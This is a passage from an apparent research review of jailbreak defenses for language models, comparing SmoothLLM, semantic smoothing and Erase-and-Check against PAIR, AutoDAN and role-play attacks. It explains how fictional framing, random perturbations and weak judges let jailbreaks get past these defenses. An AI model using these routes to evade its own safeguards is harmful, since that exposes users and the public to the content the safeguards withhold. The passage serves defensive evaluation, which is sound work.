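On Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. Its certificate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only attacks that fail once enough characters change. Pratap and colleagues hypothesize that random character changes leave the story understandable but make it look less like the text from which the model learned to refuse. A model that strongly tends to refuse would still do so, but one close to the borderline might answer.

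If the hypothesis is right, changing more characters should make the rise larger on borderline models, but the audit did not test this. The hypothesis is still plausible, because small disturbances could well matter most for requests that models answer relatively often, where Larsen found that their decisions varied most between runs. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* that random changes can turn refusals into answers, so attackers can also benefit from trying many random variants.

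SmoothLLM, however, returns a jailbreak only if at least six of the ten copies produce one, so an occasional answer would not defeat it.

Voting could also explain part of the rise. The undefended rate comes from a single response to each prompt, whereas a majority vote makes prompts that usually jailbreak the model succeed even more often. Even with the mix of prompts most favourable to the attacker, voting alone could raise an expected rate of 24% to only about 30%. The remaining eight points of the rise would have to come from the character changes or from chance.

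The difference could plausibly be due to chance. Pratap and colleagues report p ≈ 0.03, meaning that a difference this large would appear about 3% of the time if SmoothLLM had no effect, but they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Even counting only the two vulnerable models and these four defenses gives eight comparisons, for which a simple correction would require p below about 0.006.

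The paper's test also treats the two runs as if they used different prompts. The strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts changed in each direction, which the paper does not report. If 14 prompts went from being refused to being answered and none went the other way, the effect would be almost certain (p ≈ 0.0001). If all 24 of the original jailbreaks failed and 38 others succeeded, the effect would be doubtful (p ≈ 0.1).

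Self-denoised and semantic smoothing also raised the rate on Phi-4, to 36% and 32%, but these are not independent confirmations because the audit compared all three defenses with the same undefended run. If the rate in that run was unusually low, all three would look harmful. Single responses are unreliable enough for this to matter. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 at temperature 0.7, the label of one response matched the majority label of five responses for 93% of plainly harmful requests.

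A better comparison would run each unaltered prompt ten times, take the same vote, and then repeat the process with altered copies. Any remaining difference would come from the alterations.

SmoothLLM runs only altered copies of a prompt, so it may answer a prompt that the model would have refused in its original form. An operator can prevent this, even without knowing why it happens, by also running the original and refusing whenever the model refuses it. This takes one more model call. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing already gives similar protection because its answers come from the original prompt.

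### Earlier tests in which the defenses worked

In other studies, transformations stopped many fluent attacks. SmoothLLM more than halved PAIR's average success rate, and semantic smoothing did even better on Vicuna. Semantic smoothing also helped against attackers who revised their prompts with the defense in place. In these adaptive tests, Ji and colleagues found that it cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 34% and AutoDAN's from 90% to 42%. On GPT-3.5, Lin and colleagues found that adaptive PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against SmoothLLM, 22% against semantic smoothing and 16% against their own method.

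Many PAIR prompts are fluent stories with no suffix to delete, and Ji and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both count PAIR among the attacks that work through meaning. Pratap and colleagues instead class it with the suffix attacks. That classification would remove the conflict, but it doesn't fit the fluent prompts, so the conflict needs another explanation, and several may apply at once.

Some rewrites remove the framing that a prompt uses to justify its request. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a PAIR prompt asks for help with a crime on behalf of a character in a world where crime is legal. A summary of the prompt keeps the character and the request but drops the statement that crime is legal.

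The audit's version of semantic smoothing may have wasted this advantage. It used seven copies of each prompt, and the method has seven kinds of rewriting, so only one of the seven votes may have come from a summary. Pratap and colleagues don't say whether they trained the network that chooses the rewriting for each prompt. In Ji and colleagues' tests, that network worked much better than a random choice.

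Another explanation is how the researchers chose their attack prompts. Ji and colleagues' static tests started from an undefended success rate of 100% on Vicuna, so every prompt had already worked on that model. PAIR revises a prompt until one response succeeds, and some of those successes may be luck. If so, a few prompts would fail when tried again unchanged. This could explain why spelling correction cut PAIR's success rate from 100% to 52%, although Ji and colleagues call the defense ineffective against PAIR because the prompts contain few spelling errors.

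*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defenses, gives another hint of this. On GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 71% to 5%, but a perplexity filter, which should let most fluent prompts through, also cut it to 17%. Much of SmoothLLM's apparent benefit on this model may therefore have had little to do with altering the prompt. The audit's public prompts had not been selected by a search against the models under test, so lucky successes would not have inflated the success rate without a defense in the same way.

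Measured success rates also depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR on Llama 2 and found a success rate of 88% when any response without a refusal phrase counted, 60% with a trained classifier, and 8% when a language model also assessed how specific and convincing the answer was. Part of the difference comes from how each method selected among several responses. Success rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, though a difference in judges alone wouldn't normally make the same defense look helpful in one study and harmful in another.

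A weak judge can also undermine the defense itself. The benchmark's version of SmoothLLM used the first Llama Guard to label responses for the vote. In a separate comparison with human experts, that model missed 61% of jailbreaks. Even if all ten copies jailbreak the target model, such a judge may label most of the responses safe, and SmoothLLM will then return one of those harmful responses to the user.

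*JailbreakBench* provides the closest comparison with the audit, in its test of a popular handwritten role-play template. Without a defense, the template worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna. SmoothLLM reduced this only to 73%, which agrees with the audit's finding that character changes do little against role-plays. Erase-and-Check reduced it to 1%, which does not agree with the audit.

Erase-and-Check's theorem doesn't explain this success, because a role-play template is not a suffix added to a plain request. The safety filter probably explains most of it, since it also checks the whole prompt and can reject a role-play before anything is deleted if it detects the role-play's purpose. The dilemma applies to defenses that rely on a transformation to break the attack, and a filter that detects the purpose doesn't need that transformation.

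### What transformations do to harmless prompts

The audit left out harmless prompts, so it tested only whether the attacks survive. Ji and colleagues measured how each kind of rewriting affects both attacks and harmless prompts. The table gives their results on Vicuna for five kinds of rewriting, each with a vote over several rewritten copies of the prompt.

| Rewriting | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed |
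|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Correct the spelling | 52% | 50% | 42.9% |
| Put verbs in the past tense | 50% | 48% | 42.0% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 48% | 44% | 37.8% |
| Reformat with headings and lists | 34% | 36% | 35.8% |
| Translate into French | 46% | 48% | 30.1% |

The lightest changes did the least harm to ordinary instructions but left about half of the attacks working. Reformatting stopped more attacks but reduced the share of instructions followed by 11 percentage points. These results show the trade-off expected from the dilemma, though in a less absolute form. Translation is an exception, since it did worse than reformatting on all three measures.

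SmoothLLM's random character swaps did worse still. They more than halved the share of instructions the model followed, yet about half of the PAIR and AutoDAN attacks still worked. This is probably because an ordinary instruction may state a requirement only once, whereas a long role-play describes its characters and rules several times, so enough of the role-play survives the swaps. The amount of text a transformation changes therefore doesn't reliably predict which meaning it destroys.

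Erase-and-Check stopped most of the attacks in the same tests, letting through 10% of PAIR prompts and 2% of AutoDAN prompts. But it also rejected many harmless prompts, so Vicuna followed only 22.9% of the instructions. On Qwen2.5, a newer model, Lin and colleagues found that Erase-and-Check cut PAIR's success rate from 32% to 6% and the share of instructions followed from 61.6% to 34.4%.

*JailbreakBench* reports that defenses interfered less with harmless requests. Its 100 harmless requests cover the same topics as its harmful ones, and none of the defenses made Vicuna or Llama 2 refuse many more of the harmless ones. But the benchmark counted only refusals, so a model that answers a garbled request but ignores half of it would pass this test and fail Ji and colleagues'. The filters also differed between the two studies, so Erase-and-Check may have rejected fewer harmless prompts in one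 than in the other.

Removing the frame can distort harmless requests, and neither test measures this directly. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a retired teacher secretly reads out exam answers, the frame is what the novelist wants. A summary that keeps only "read out the exam answers" turns a harmless request into one that the helper should refuse. To avoid this, the defense has to identify what the user wants before it chooses a transformation, and a system that can do that reliably could refuse the attack without transforming the prompt.
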